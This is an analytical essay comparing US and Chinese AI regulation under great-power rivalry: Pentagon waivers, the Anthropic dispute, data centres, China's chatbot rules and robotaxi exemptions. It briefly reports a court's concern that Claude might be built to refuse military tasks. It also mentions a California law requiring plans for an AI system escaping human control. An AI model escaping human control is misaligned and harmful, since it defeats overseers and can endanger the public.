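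Most of the other rules that the United States lacks were never enacted. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law under Biden either, even in the two years when Democrats controlled both houses. Rivalry with China may have helped prevent one, but so may the usual difficulty of passing any large bill. Agencies waive existing rules for military projects and driverless cars, but federal law had few rules written specifically for AI that they could waive.

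The total amount of AI regulation, including state laws, has probably increased. A company that trains frontier models had more binding legal duties in the United States in December 2026 than when Trump took office in January 2025, although nearly all the new ones came from the states. The race argument has therefore done more to prevent federal regulation of AI than to reduce regulation in the country as a whole.

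### How much rivalry explains

Other motives would have produced most of the same federal proposals. Technology companies had spent years asking Congress to replace state privacy laws with a single federal one, and disagreement over preemption helped defeat privacy bills in 2022 and 2024. The companies would have had the same commercial reason to seek preemption of state AI laws even if China had been far behind. Schruers told the panel in December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", which is an argument about the cost of complying with different laws.

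Ideology explains other actions better than rivalry does, such as the attack on Colorado's discrimination law and the general order on deregulation. The best evidence for rivalry is that Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for a specific decision, cancelling the May signing. But his advisers and several technology executives wanted it cancelled for other reasons.

Some of the clearest effects of the rivalry on Congress have been moves towards stricter rules. In November 2026 the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip exports. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. House members from both parties also launched an AI safety caucus that aims to reduce the technology's dangers without giving up American leadership.

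The European Union offers a rough comparison, since it is not one of the two main rivals. In July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. European officials wanted to make their companies more competitive, and the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were also late. A government can therefore loosen AI rules because of general worries about its economy, without trying to beat a particular country.

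But Europe's decision does not rule out rivalry as a cause. European politicians worry about falling behind both the United States and China, and American deregulation may have increased the pressure on them. Worry about competitiveness led the EU to delay its main rules, but it kept them and added a ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented.

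## US waivers for military AI and data centres

Congress refused to override state AI laws for Trump, but he doesn't need its vote to set aside rules that the executive branch wrote for itself, including many of those on military AI. He has less power over data centres because their builders usually also need approval from local officials and a connection from an electricity company.

### Hegseth's memorandum

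The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued Hegseth's AI strategy as a memorandum on 9 January 2026. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He referred to adversaries but did not name China in the unclassified text. He set several deadlines:

- Military users should get the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
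- Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give their first demonstrations. They include AI agents that help plan campaigns and strikes, and a chatbot portal called GenAI.mil.
- Within 180 days, the Pentagon had to start writing permission for "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the official in charge of research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the "blockers" he wanted removed include testing, certification, contracting rules and security approvals for software. For example, it could let a unit use a new model before the model passes a test required only by a Pentagon instruction. The memorandum doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders can't easily find out what it has waived.

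Hegseth said in a speech that the Pentagon now treated barriers such as testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a law article from George Washington University, argues that his approach turns oversight from the starting point into an exception to be negotiated. It adds that the Pentagon is losing the contracting staff who would have to judge when an exception is safe.

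Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" can be right for some uses of AI but not others. Suppose that testing a new model takes 60 days and that one model in ten has a serious fault. Testing ten models would then delay access to better software by 600 days in total and prevent one faulty release. That delay is probably worthwhile for software that picks targets but not for software that drafts emails. Hegseth applied the claim to military AI in general and gave no estimate of either risk.

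On 5 June 2026 Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives rivalry as one reason, describing competitors as deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". But Trump also required agencies to test their AI systems and ensure they could control them. Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy in Biden's Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum. His colleague Vinh Nguyen thinks it requires speed and safeguards together (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

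### Rules that nobody had to waive

The Pentagon can also become less cautious without a waiver. In May 2025, eight months before his memorandum, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the office then dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, but both authors think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone sooner.

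Congress has passed some rules that the board can't waive. Many of the nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to develop standards for using AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*). Yet Kane and Chaudhry report that by August the Pentagon had missed the act's deadlines for setting up a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee.

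Other safeguards were never binding, such as the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, but four said their project's requirements did not match them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. In February, only three of the ten posts in the office that teaches staff about the principles were filled (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). The 10 projects surveyed are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

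### What the military uses

GenAI.mil gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, mainly for office work. Its reported number of users rose from more than a million by 9 February 2026 (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026) to 1.3 million in May (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026) and 1.7 million by early July (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Plans to Bring New Models to GenAI.mil*, 2026).

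In September, an official gave the same figure of 1.7 million users, out of three million personnel, and estimated that about half a million used AI nearly every day. He said only about 80,000 had used generative AI when Trump returned to office (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher figure from another senior official that same week. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the officials counted different things.

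Hegseth's waivers probably caused little of this growth. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, a month before his memorandum, and bought products that companies had already built. About 57 per cent of personnel had tried it by September. That is not far above the 41 per cent of Americans who already used generative AI for work in November 2025, although the two figures measure different things.

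Harder projects have moved more slowly. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating the pace-setting projects. They also report that a single security approval can take 12 to 18 months, and that no defence decision-maker in a mid-2026 survey reported getting one in under six months. The board can't supply computers or trained engineers by waiving a rule, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the conference Harper covered that he was worried about a shortage of computing power.

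The military has also used AI in combat. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, Palantir's targeting system. Kane and Chaudhry report that it generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven's current accuracy is not public. In the latest public test, from 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

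Rivalry with China is only one explanation for the hurry. A commander at war with Iran wants faster targeting whatever China does. When Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he pointed to the spread of cheap, precise weapons, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* says drones have been decisive in Ukraine. Suppliers also encourage the argument that the US is in a race with China. According to the Brennan Center, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said the West lost its ability to deter China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Palantir sells software that the Pentagon could buy more easily if there were fewer rules.

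But officials do use the race argument to reject caution. In September 2026, when several AI executives were calling for slower development, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reports.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the limits. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026)). On 1 May the Pentagon announced that other companies would provide AI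 for its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to The Washington Times (2026). Kane and Chaudhry say this raised the number of approved suppliers from one to eight.

Two courts reached different conclusions about the label. In August federal judge Rita Lin in California ruled it illegal. She found that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology only days before calling it a security risk (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label issued under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says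 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

Rivalry with China only partly explains this dispute. A government that feared losing a race would have reason to keep a model it was already using in combat, and also to avoid a supplier whose software might refuse an order in a war. But Lin's finding of retaliation points to a domestic motive, and a government can want full control over its tools even without a rival.

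Trump's June memorandum makes the Pentagon's position general policy. The policy bars suppliers from blocking or degrading AI systems the government relies on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against it. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year. Such a waiver could keep a cautious supplier in place, so it would not necessarily reduce safety.

### Faster permits and reactor licences

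Trump signed several orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025 and one on data centres on 23 July, the day the White House published the Action Plan. The July order, Executive Order 14318, covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. It also covers the power lines and other equipment that serve them. The order shortens environmental reviews in three main ways:

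- Agencies should make more use of categorical exclusions, which excuse whole classes of project from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act.
- Agencies should presume that this act does not apply to a project merely because it receives federal money, if that money pays for less than half of the cost.
- Officials should assess the effects of common construction work on endangered species for ten years of projects at once.

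Trump said the July order was needed to extend America's lead in technology, without naming China. His advisers did name China in the Action Plan, contrasting the rapid expansion of its grid with America's stagnant power capacity. One of the May orders on nuclear power refers to a global race to dominate AI.

Executive Order 14300, also issued in May, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, 18 months to decide on applications for new ones. The faster drug reviews of the 1990s showed that a deadline need not lower safety, but they came with money for more staff. Trump told the commission to cut staff overall, though he allowed its licensing teams to grow. He also told it to reconsider the scientific model behind its radiation limits, which could change how well the public is protected.

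Some nuclear reviews did finish early. The commission approved NuScale's small reactor design ahead of schedule on 29 May 2025, but this was only six days after Trump's orders, so the orders can't have been the reason. It also completed its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about eight months earlier than first planned. It brought that date forward after the May orders, which may have contributed. But in a 2024 law signed by Biden, Congress had already told the commission to work faster. The reactor will not produce electricity for several years.

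The July order probably affects data centres less than it appears to, because the National Environmental Policy Act applies only to federal actions. A company that builds on private land without federal money often needs no review under the act. Congress had also already set time limits for these reviews in 2023. Builders often wait longer for electricity than for a federal permit. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, for example, is due to restart to supply power for Microsoft's data centres. In June 2025, its owner moved the planned restart from 2028 to 2027 after the regional grid operator decided to connect the plant sooner.

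### Resistance to data centres

People who live near a data centre may notice its noise, its water use and its effect on their electricity bills. If an electricity company spends $1 billion on new lines for data centres and divides the cost equally among two million customers, each pays $500. They would see the higher bill but might not know which project caused it.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a large proposed data centre into the city, where it would have used city water. The vote led the developer to redesign the project to use less water, but the project continued on land outside the city limits.

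Texas welcomes data centres, but its Republican legislature passed a law in June 2025 that lets the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency and makes those users pay for studies of their connection to the grid. According to Crowell & Moring, voters in November 2026 passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres and elected to Congress William Lawrence of Michigan, who had campaigned mainly on his opposition to local data centres.

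Federal politicians have started to combine faster permits with protection for electricity customers. In September 2026 the Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito and others introduced a bill that would change federal permitting. It would also direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states, to protect customers from costs that data centres cause. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the bill, according to Crowell & Moring, but still had to consider amendments and hold a final vote. The vote suggests that senators from both parties saw a need to protect customers while speeding up construction. In the House, the Democrat Greg Landsman has proposed making data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need.

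### Who can say no

A military AI tool may need several approvals, but Hegseth oversees most of the people who give them, and the board can waive many of them together. The approvals for a data centre come from separate bodies. Suppose a project needs five approvals and has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one. Its chance of getting all five is 59 per cent, which rises only to about 66 per cent if the president waives one.

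The public also sees less of what can go wrong with military AI than with data centres. People may notice a data centre's effect on their electricity bills, but they can't see classified test results. The people an attack kills by mistake usually can't vote in American elections. Auditors and judges have revealed some of the Pentagon's decisions, but months after officials made them, whereas opponents of a data centre can go to a public meeting before construction begins.

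This comparison suggests that rivalry loosens rules most easily where one official can waive them and the people at risk have little say. But falling behind in weapons could mean losing a war, so officials might accept more risk from military AI than from data centres even if they had to seek local consent.

The Department of Homeland Security has also given its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including bans on particular uses, as long as the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Most of the department's work is domestic and has little to do with competing with China. This is some evidence that an agency may loosen its own rules mainly because it can, with or without a foreign rival.

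The government can also treat data centres as a military matter. In one of the May orders, Trump told the Energy Department to designate AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities where appropriate. Reactors that the department or the armed forces build for their own purposes don't need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A data centre on federal land with its own reactor would depend less on a town council or the local grid, and its neighbours would have fewer ways to object.

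## China's adoption targets and AI rules

American officials have tried to speed up AI mainly by removing obstacles. Chinese officials have also set numerical targets for how widely people and firms should use it, and have kept writing new AI rules while pursuing those targets.

### The AI Plus targets

On 26 August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its plan for the AI Plus (AI+) initiative. The plan's target is for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare (including work, education and health care), government, and international cooperation.

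The State Council did not say whether the 70 per cent refers to people, firms or devices. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones, computers, cars and home appliances, so the country could come close to the target just by replacing old devices. Suppose people replace a third of their phones each year, and AI phones make up 40, 60 and then 80 per cent of sales. After three years, 60 per cent of the phones in use would be AI phones, even if nobody used the AI features.

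In July 2026 an official expected AI phones and computers to outsell other models that year for the first time, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Индустриите, свързани с изкуствения интелект в Китай* (2026).

Use by firms is harder to judge. In July an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, put AI penetration in key industries above 80 per cent, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】發改委* (2026). The same month, an industry ministry official put it above 30 per cent among major large and medium-sized firms, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Both figures could be right if the NDRC counts an industry as using AI when only some of its firms do. In early December the ministry again reported a figure above 30 per cent, this time for large industrial firms, according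 to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026). None of these figures measures progress towards the official target, which concerns devices and agents.

### How officials promote AI

The State Council told every province and ministry to carry out the plan in a way that suits local conditions, with the NDRC coordinating. It named several tools but attached no budget to them:

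- government procurement and public funding
- long-term state investment, with arrangements for sharing losses
- national pilot bases where companies can try out applications
- more tolerance of failed trials
- training, shared data and cheaper computing power.

Ministries have since written plans for particular sectors. The manufacturing plan includes a promise to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises (translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*). On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft rules on data property rights, which it hopes will make more data available to AI developers (summarised in Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集*, 2026).

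The State Council set no performance scores for officials, but its targets give them something to beat. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) sets targets of more than 70 per cent by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and more than 80 per cent by 2027. Liaoning province wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, who wrote the report, think local officials start such projects partly to attract investment and to look competent, even where their governments are deep in debt. Mayors who want promotion have to outperform other mayors, regardless of what happens in the US AI industry.

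Chinese companies compete with each other too. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and others have spent tens of billions of yuan on subsidies for AI services, including very cheap drinks for customers who order through a chatbot, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026).

### Growth or rivalry

The State Council's plan presents AI as a source of growth, productivity and better public services, and doesn't name the United States or any other rival. Chen Changsheng, who helped draft the government's annual work report for 2026, gave similar reasons when he spoke of opening "new spaces for economic growth".

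The timing also suggests domestic motives. Chen said that AI Plus had appeared in three consecutive work reports, which dates it to the spring of 2024, before DeepSeek's success and Trump's return to office. Singer and Sheehan describe it as an offshoot of Internet+, an earlier campaign to spread internet use through the economy, so the government could have come up with AI Plus without an AI race.

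Some official texts do show a concern with global rank and technological independence. In CSET's translation, the manufacturing plan calls for a "secure and reliable supply" of AI technology and an industry among the world's largest. The draft five-year plan of March 2026 includes research into how to develop artificial general intelligence, according to Xinhua's *Çin Hükümet Raporu*. These aims concern chips and models more than the use of AI in shops and hospitals.

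Beijing's silence about a rival is weak evidence that rivalry isn't driving its AI adoption campaign, because talk of beating America would undermine another of its aims. It wants to persuade poorer countries that its AI is an "international public good". Rivalry may have made the campaign larger or more urgent than China's shrinking workforce and slow growth alone would have, but the published targets don't show by how much.

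### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

China's first AI rules dealt with what people see online. In March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began requiring companies to register recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or news stories a user sees next. Platforms also added a way to turn recommendations off. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, requiring labels on AI-generated content and real-name registration for deepfake services.

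In April 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) proposed rules for generative AI. The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) compares the two texts.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of content | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take appropriate measures |
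| Model produces illegal content | Provider must retrain it within three months | No three-month deadline |
| User breaks the rules | Provider must suspend or end the service | Provider may warn the user or limit some functions |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No specific ban |

The CAC also limited the final measures to services offered to the public in China. A bank that uses a model internally, or a company that sells one to factories, doesn't have to comply. This exemption probably matters more for adoption than any other change, because the measures don't cover most of the industrial uses that AI Plus promotes.

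Chinese scholars had published detailed criticisms of the draft, and Baidu and other companies had lobbied quietly against it. The NDRC signed the final text immediately after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, which in Chinese bureaucracy shows how much influence it had gained. A leading legal scholar titled an article "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which summed up the new mood.

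The government put off a general AI law during the same period. The State Council had included one in its legislative plan for 2023, but then chose to add to existing rules step by step. In July 2026 the NDRC was still only promising to speed up AI legislation. Regulators can revise the narrower rules quickly, and Sheehan quotes officials calling this method "small, fast, flexible". Those rules are also binding, so the lack of a general law doesn't prove that regulation is weak.

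### How a chatbot gets approval

A company that wants to release a chatbot in China goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether the public will use the service and whether the service could influence public opinion. If either answer is no, it doesn't need approval under the 2023 measures.
2. It screens the training data and asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subversion to age discrimination. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be "correct".
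3. It registers its algorithm and submits a security assessment to the CAC. Lawyers told Zhang that since late 2023 many companies have only had to file the assessment with a local office, and no longer need a licence.
4. Officials review the documents. Specialist CAC teams also carry out audits that concentrate on how the model answers political questions.
5. After the release, the company has to label the content its model generates.

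In a test of 2,000 questions, a model could give 200 forbidden answers and still pass. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may tolerate this because a chatbot answers one person, while a social media post can reach millions. An occasional chatbot remark about Tiananmen therefore does less damage to the party. If officials decided chatbots were less dangerous than they had feared, they would have relaxed the rules even without American competition.

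The CAC added 64 services to its register in 2023 and 238 in 2024, which Singer and Sheehan describe as faster approval. But the 2023 measures were in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose only from about 14 to about 20. Some of that increase may reflect more applications.

### Labels, fines and artificial companions

The government has tightened several rules since 2025. In March 2025 the CAC issued labelling rules, which took effect in September and require companies to mark AI-generated content with a visible notice and hidden data in the file. In October the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding its first clause on AI. The amendment also lets regulators fine first offences, for which they could previously only give a warning. Companies can now be fined up to 10 million yuan, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter*.

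Human-like services came next. Some users spend months or years in conversation with AI partners that have fixed names and personalities, and Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence on them as a risk in its own right, according to a blog at the University of Cologne. The CAC published draft rules in December 2025. Picozza (2026), in *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*, lists their main requirements:

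- Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours.
- They must recognise signs of extreme distress or addiction and step in.
- They need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child.
- They must complete a security assessment when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones.

The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version in April 2026, and it took effect in July. It seems narrower than the draft because it covers only "sustained" emotional interaction. The draft covered emotional interaction in general, according to CoinGeek's *China moves to rein in 'anthropomorphic' AI chatbots*. Even so, the rules impose new costs on Chinese companies in a growing market, largely to protect users.

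### Looser when behind, tighter when secure

Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders loosen control of AI when they think the country is behind and tighten it when they feel secure. They divide the record into four periods.

| Period | How leaders saw China's position | Economic growth | AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Very few |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Tighter |
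| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Looser |
| Since early 2025 | Confident again | Weak | Tighter so far |

If this is right, rivalry weakens Chinese regulation, but only while China is losing. The best evidence is that China softened its generative AI rules in 2023. The United States had restricted chip sales in October 2022, and ChatGPT appeared a month later. Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China, according to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

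The timing only roughly fits the claim that rivalry with the US loosened China's rules. The CAC wrote its strict draft five months after ChatGPT appeared, when Chinese leaders already had good reason to feel behind. The rules were loosened only after companies, scholars and the NDRC had argued for it. The economy was also in trouble, with youth unemployment above 20 per cent, and any government in that position might have eased the pressure on a promising industry.

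Singer and Sheehan think the period since 2025 can help separate the effects of confidence and economic growth. Chinese models have been strong while the economy has been weak, so leaders who cared mainly about growth should have kept the rules loose. But Chinese authorities have written about 20 AI regulations since June 2025, according to an official quoted in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). That suggests confidence matters more than growth.

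But some of the tightening had begun earlier, when China was supposedly relaxing its rules. A standards committee issued guidance on labelling in August 2023, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law firm's review of Chinese regulation. The European Union and California have adopted labelling duties too, so the spread of convincing fakes may explain China's rules better than its confidence does.

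Events in 2026 fit the theory less well. Sheehan writes that American companies had regained some of their advantage by June 2026. Under the theory, that should have led to looser rules, but the rules on human-like AI took effect in July and enforcement continued. Chinese leaders may not have felt behind, or may have reacted slowly. But outsiders can't measure the leaders' confidence, and inferring it from the strictness of the rules would make the explanation circular.

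Rivalry can also make China's rules stricter. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence to export the core technology of the most capable AI models. The draft covers models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or rank among the world's top ten on various measures. While the ministries consider comments, companies must already register such exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These controls protect Chinese technology from foreigners but do not make chatbots safer for people in China.

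### Were regulators lenient?

Angela Zhang, a law professor, argues that China's 2023 AI rules offered the public little protection and served mainly to signal government support for the industry to investors and officials. She disagrees with the common view that strict regulation has constrained Chinese AI. The government funds AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly. Zhang thinks American chip controls weakened that reason further by intensifying the rivalry. In her account, rivalry is only one cause of the leniency, and the weak economy is another.

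Events in 2023 and 2024 support her argument. The CAC approved the first 11 companies on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect, and soon made the procedure easier. When Zhang wrote in 2024, the authorities had not used any of the recent AI laws to hold a Chinese company responsible for harm caused by its AI.

Enforcement has increased since then. By June 2025, the main platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, at the direction of the city's internet regulator. The regulator also summoned the makers of a companion app over vulgar content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter enforcement in 2026. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports penalties for the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI over missing or faulty labels.

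Zhang's theory allows for this. She expects regulation of technology companies to go from lax to harsh and back to lax, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. But she gives no dates for this cycle, so almost any sequence of events would fit it. The tightening since 2025 is also much milder than the last harsh phase, when regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The new maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law is about $1.5 million.

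Sheehan describes China's rules as the world's most burdensome, but this conflicts with Zhang's view less than it seems to. Sheehan is writing mainly about chatbots for the public, which face heavy testing, while much of Zhang's case rests on uses that the rules don't cover. In January 2024 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, counted 238 large language models in China, of which only about 40 had approval for public release.

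### Why strict rules did not stop Chinese developers

Chinese companies caught up under these rules because, according to Sheehan, policy matters far less than money, researchers and computing power. Regulators also learned from years of meetings with companies, which made enforcement more reasonable.

The 2023 measures also help explain this. They apply only when a company offers a model to the public, so its engineers can keep improving the model while the company waits for approval. If approval is delayed by several months, the company loses customers but can continue its research.

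Computing power seems to limit Chinese AI more than regulation does. ChinaTalk cites estimates that training the largest Chinese models released by October 2026 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold for the proposed export controls.

The rules still led some companies to give up on generative AI for the public. Sheehan says these companies moved to industrial applications, so strict rules on chatbots may have helped spread AI in factories. American officials can't assume the same would happen under a rule that also covered factories and hospitals.

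### What the rules leave out

A government can control what a chatbot says about politics while paying little attention to its other dangers. Singer, quoted in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, contrasts China's emphasis on information control and data protection with California's law, which requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or kills many people. Zhang makes a similar criticism of China's security assessments and warns that fierce competition among Chinese companies has made safety a lower priority for them.

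Officials have begun to fill some of these gaps. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other agencies proposed an extra expert review for some research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems. The AI Plus plan calls for better monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Sixteen Chinese companies have also made safety commitments similar to those other companies made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, but the Chinese commitments are voluntary.

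China's rules protect workers less than they protect the party's control of information. A commentary on Caixin Global in August 2026 argued, according to the site's machine-written summary, that China's tools work better against misuse and technical faults than against job losses, and that addressing job losses would require changes to labour law. The State Council wants AI to fill jobs where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and the NDRC says it will give priority to dirty and exhausting work. But a city that has promised to reach 80 per cent adoption by 2027 also has reason to count an automated office as a success, even if its clerks lose their jobs.

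## Driverless cars under US and Chinese rules

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in both countries, so they allow a more direct comparison of the two governments than chatbots or weapons do. Since 2025, American officials have loosened some rules on driverless cars, often mentioning China when they did. Chinese officials have also approved more driverless cars, but have twice stopped issuing permits.

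### Why a car without a steering wheel needs an exemption

In the US, each manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the government does not approve them before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate later and order a recall. Many of the standards assume a human driver and require equipment such as mirrors and a brake pedal, and none of them covers how well software drives.

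Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest American robotaxi operator, has never needed an exemption of this kind because it installs its system in cars with ordinary controls (Quartz, 2026). Amazon's Zoox needs one because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals and seats four passengers face to face.

The main route is called Part 555, after the regulation that contains it:

1. The manufacturer applies to NHTSA, showing that its vehicle is as safe as one that meets the standards and that an exemption would serve the public interest.
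2. NHTSA publishes the application and invites comments.
3. NHTSA refuses or grants the exemption, and can attach conditions.
4. The manufacturer may then sell up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

An exemption on these terms does not necessarily make anyone less safe. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) lists the eight standards from which Zoox is partly exempt. Some, such as those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility, mainly help a human driver to see. But Zoox is also exempt from parts of the standard on protecting passengers in a crash, and passengers need that protection whoever is driving. Their safety depends on how carefully NHTSA checked the company's evidence.

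### What Washington loosened

Before 2025 NHTSA spent years reviewing several exemption applications without deciding them, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025). General Motors applied in 2022 for a robotaxi without a steering wheel and still had no answer when it abandoned the vehicle in 2024.

Announcing a new policy on automated vehicles in April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "we're in a race with China to out-innovate" (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework*, 2025). His first step was to let US-built vehicles use a simpler exemption programme for testing and demonstrations, which had previously covered only imports. A government would have had reason to make that change even without a rival.

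In June, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised faster exemption decisions under Part 555, partly so that American companies could "out-compete international rivals" (NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process*). NHTSA's chief counsel expected most decisions to take "months rather than years", according to Transport Topics (2025). When Zoox received a demonstration exemption that August, Duffy said that "America – not China" would shape the future of self-driving cars.

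The biggest step came on 30 July 2026, when NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year commercially for two years. NHTSA made the decision less than four months after comments on the application closed on 10 April (Land Line, *Expanding autonomous company wants to skip eight safety rules*, 2026). Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, did not name China, although the agency's administrator spoke of continuing to lead the world.

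Under NHTSA's conditions, Zoox must keep reporting data, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026), and the agency controls the service through operational authorisations that it can update as the technology matures. The safety test remained, as it did under the faster drug reviews of the 1990s. Zoox still needs state permits.

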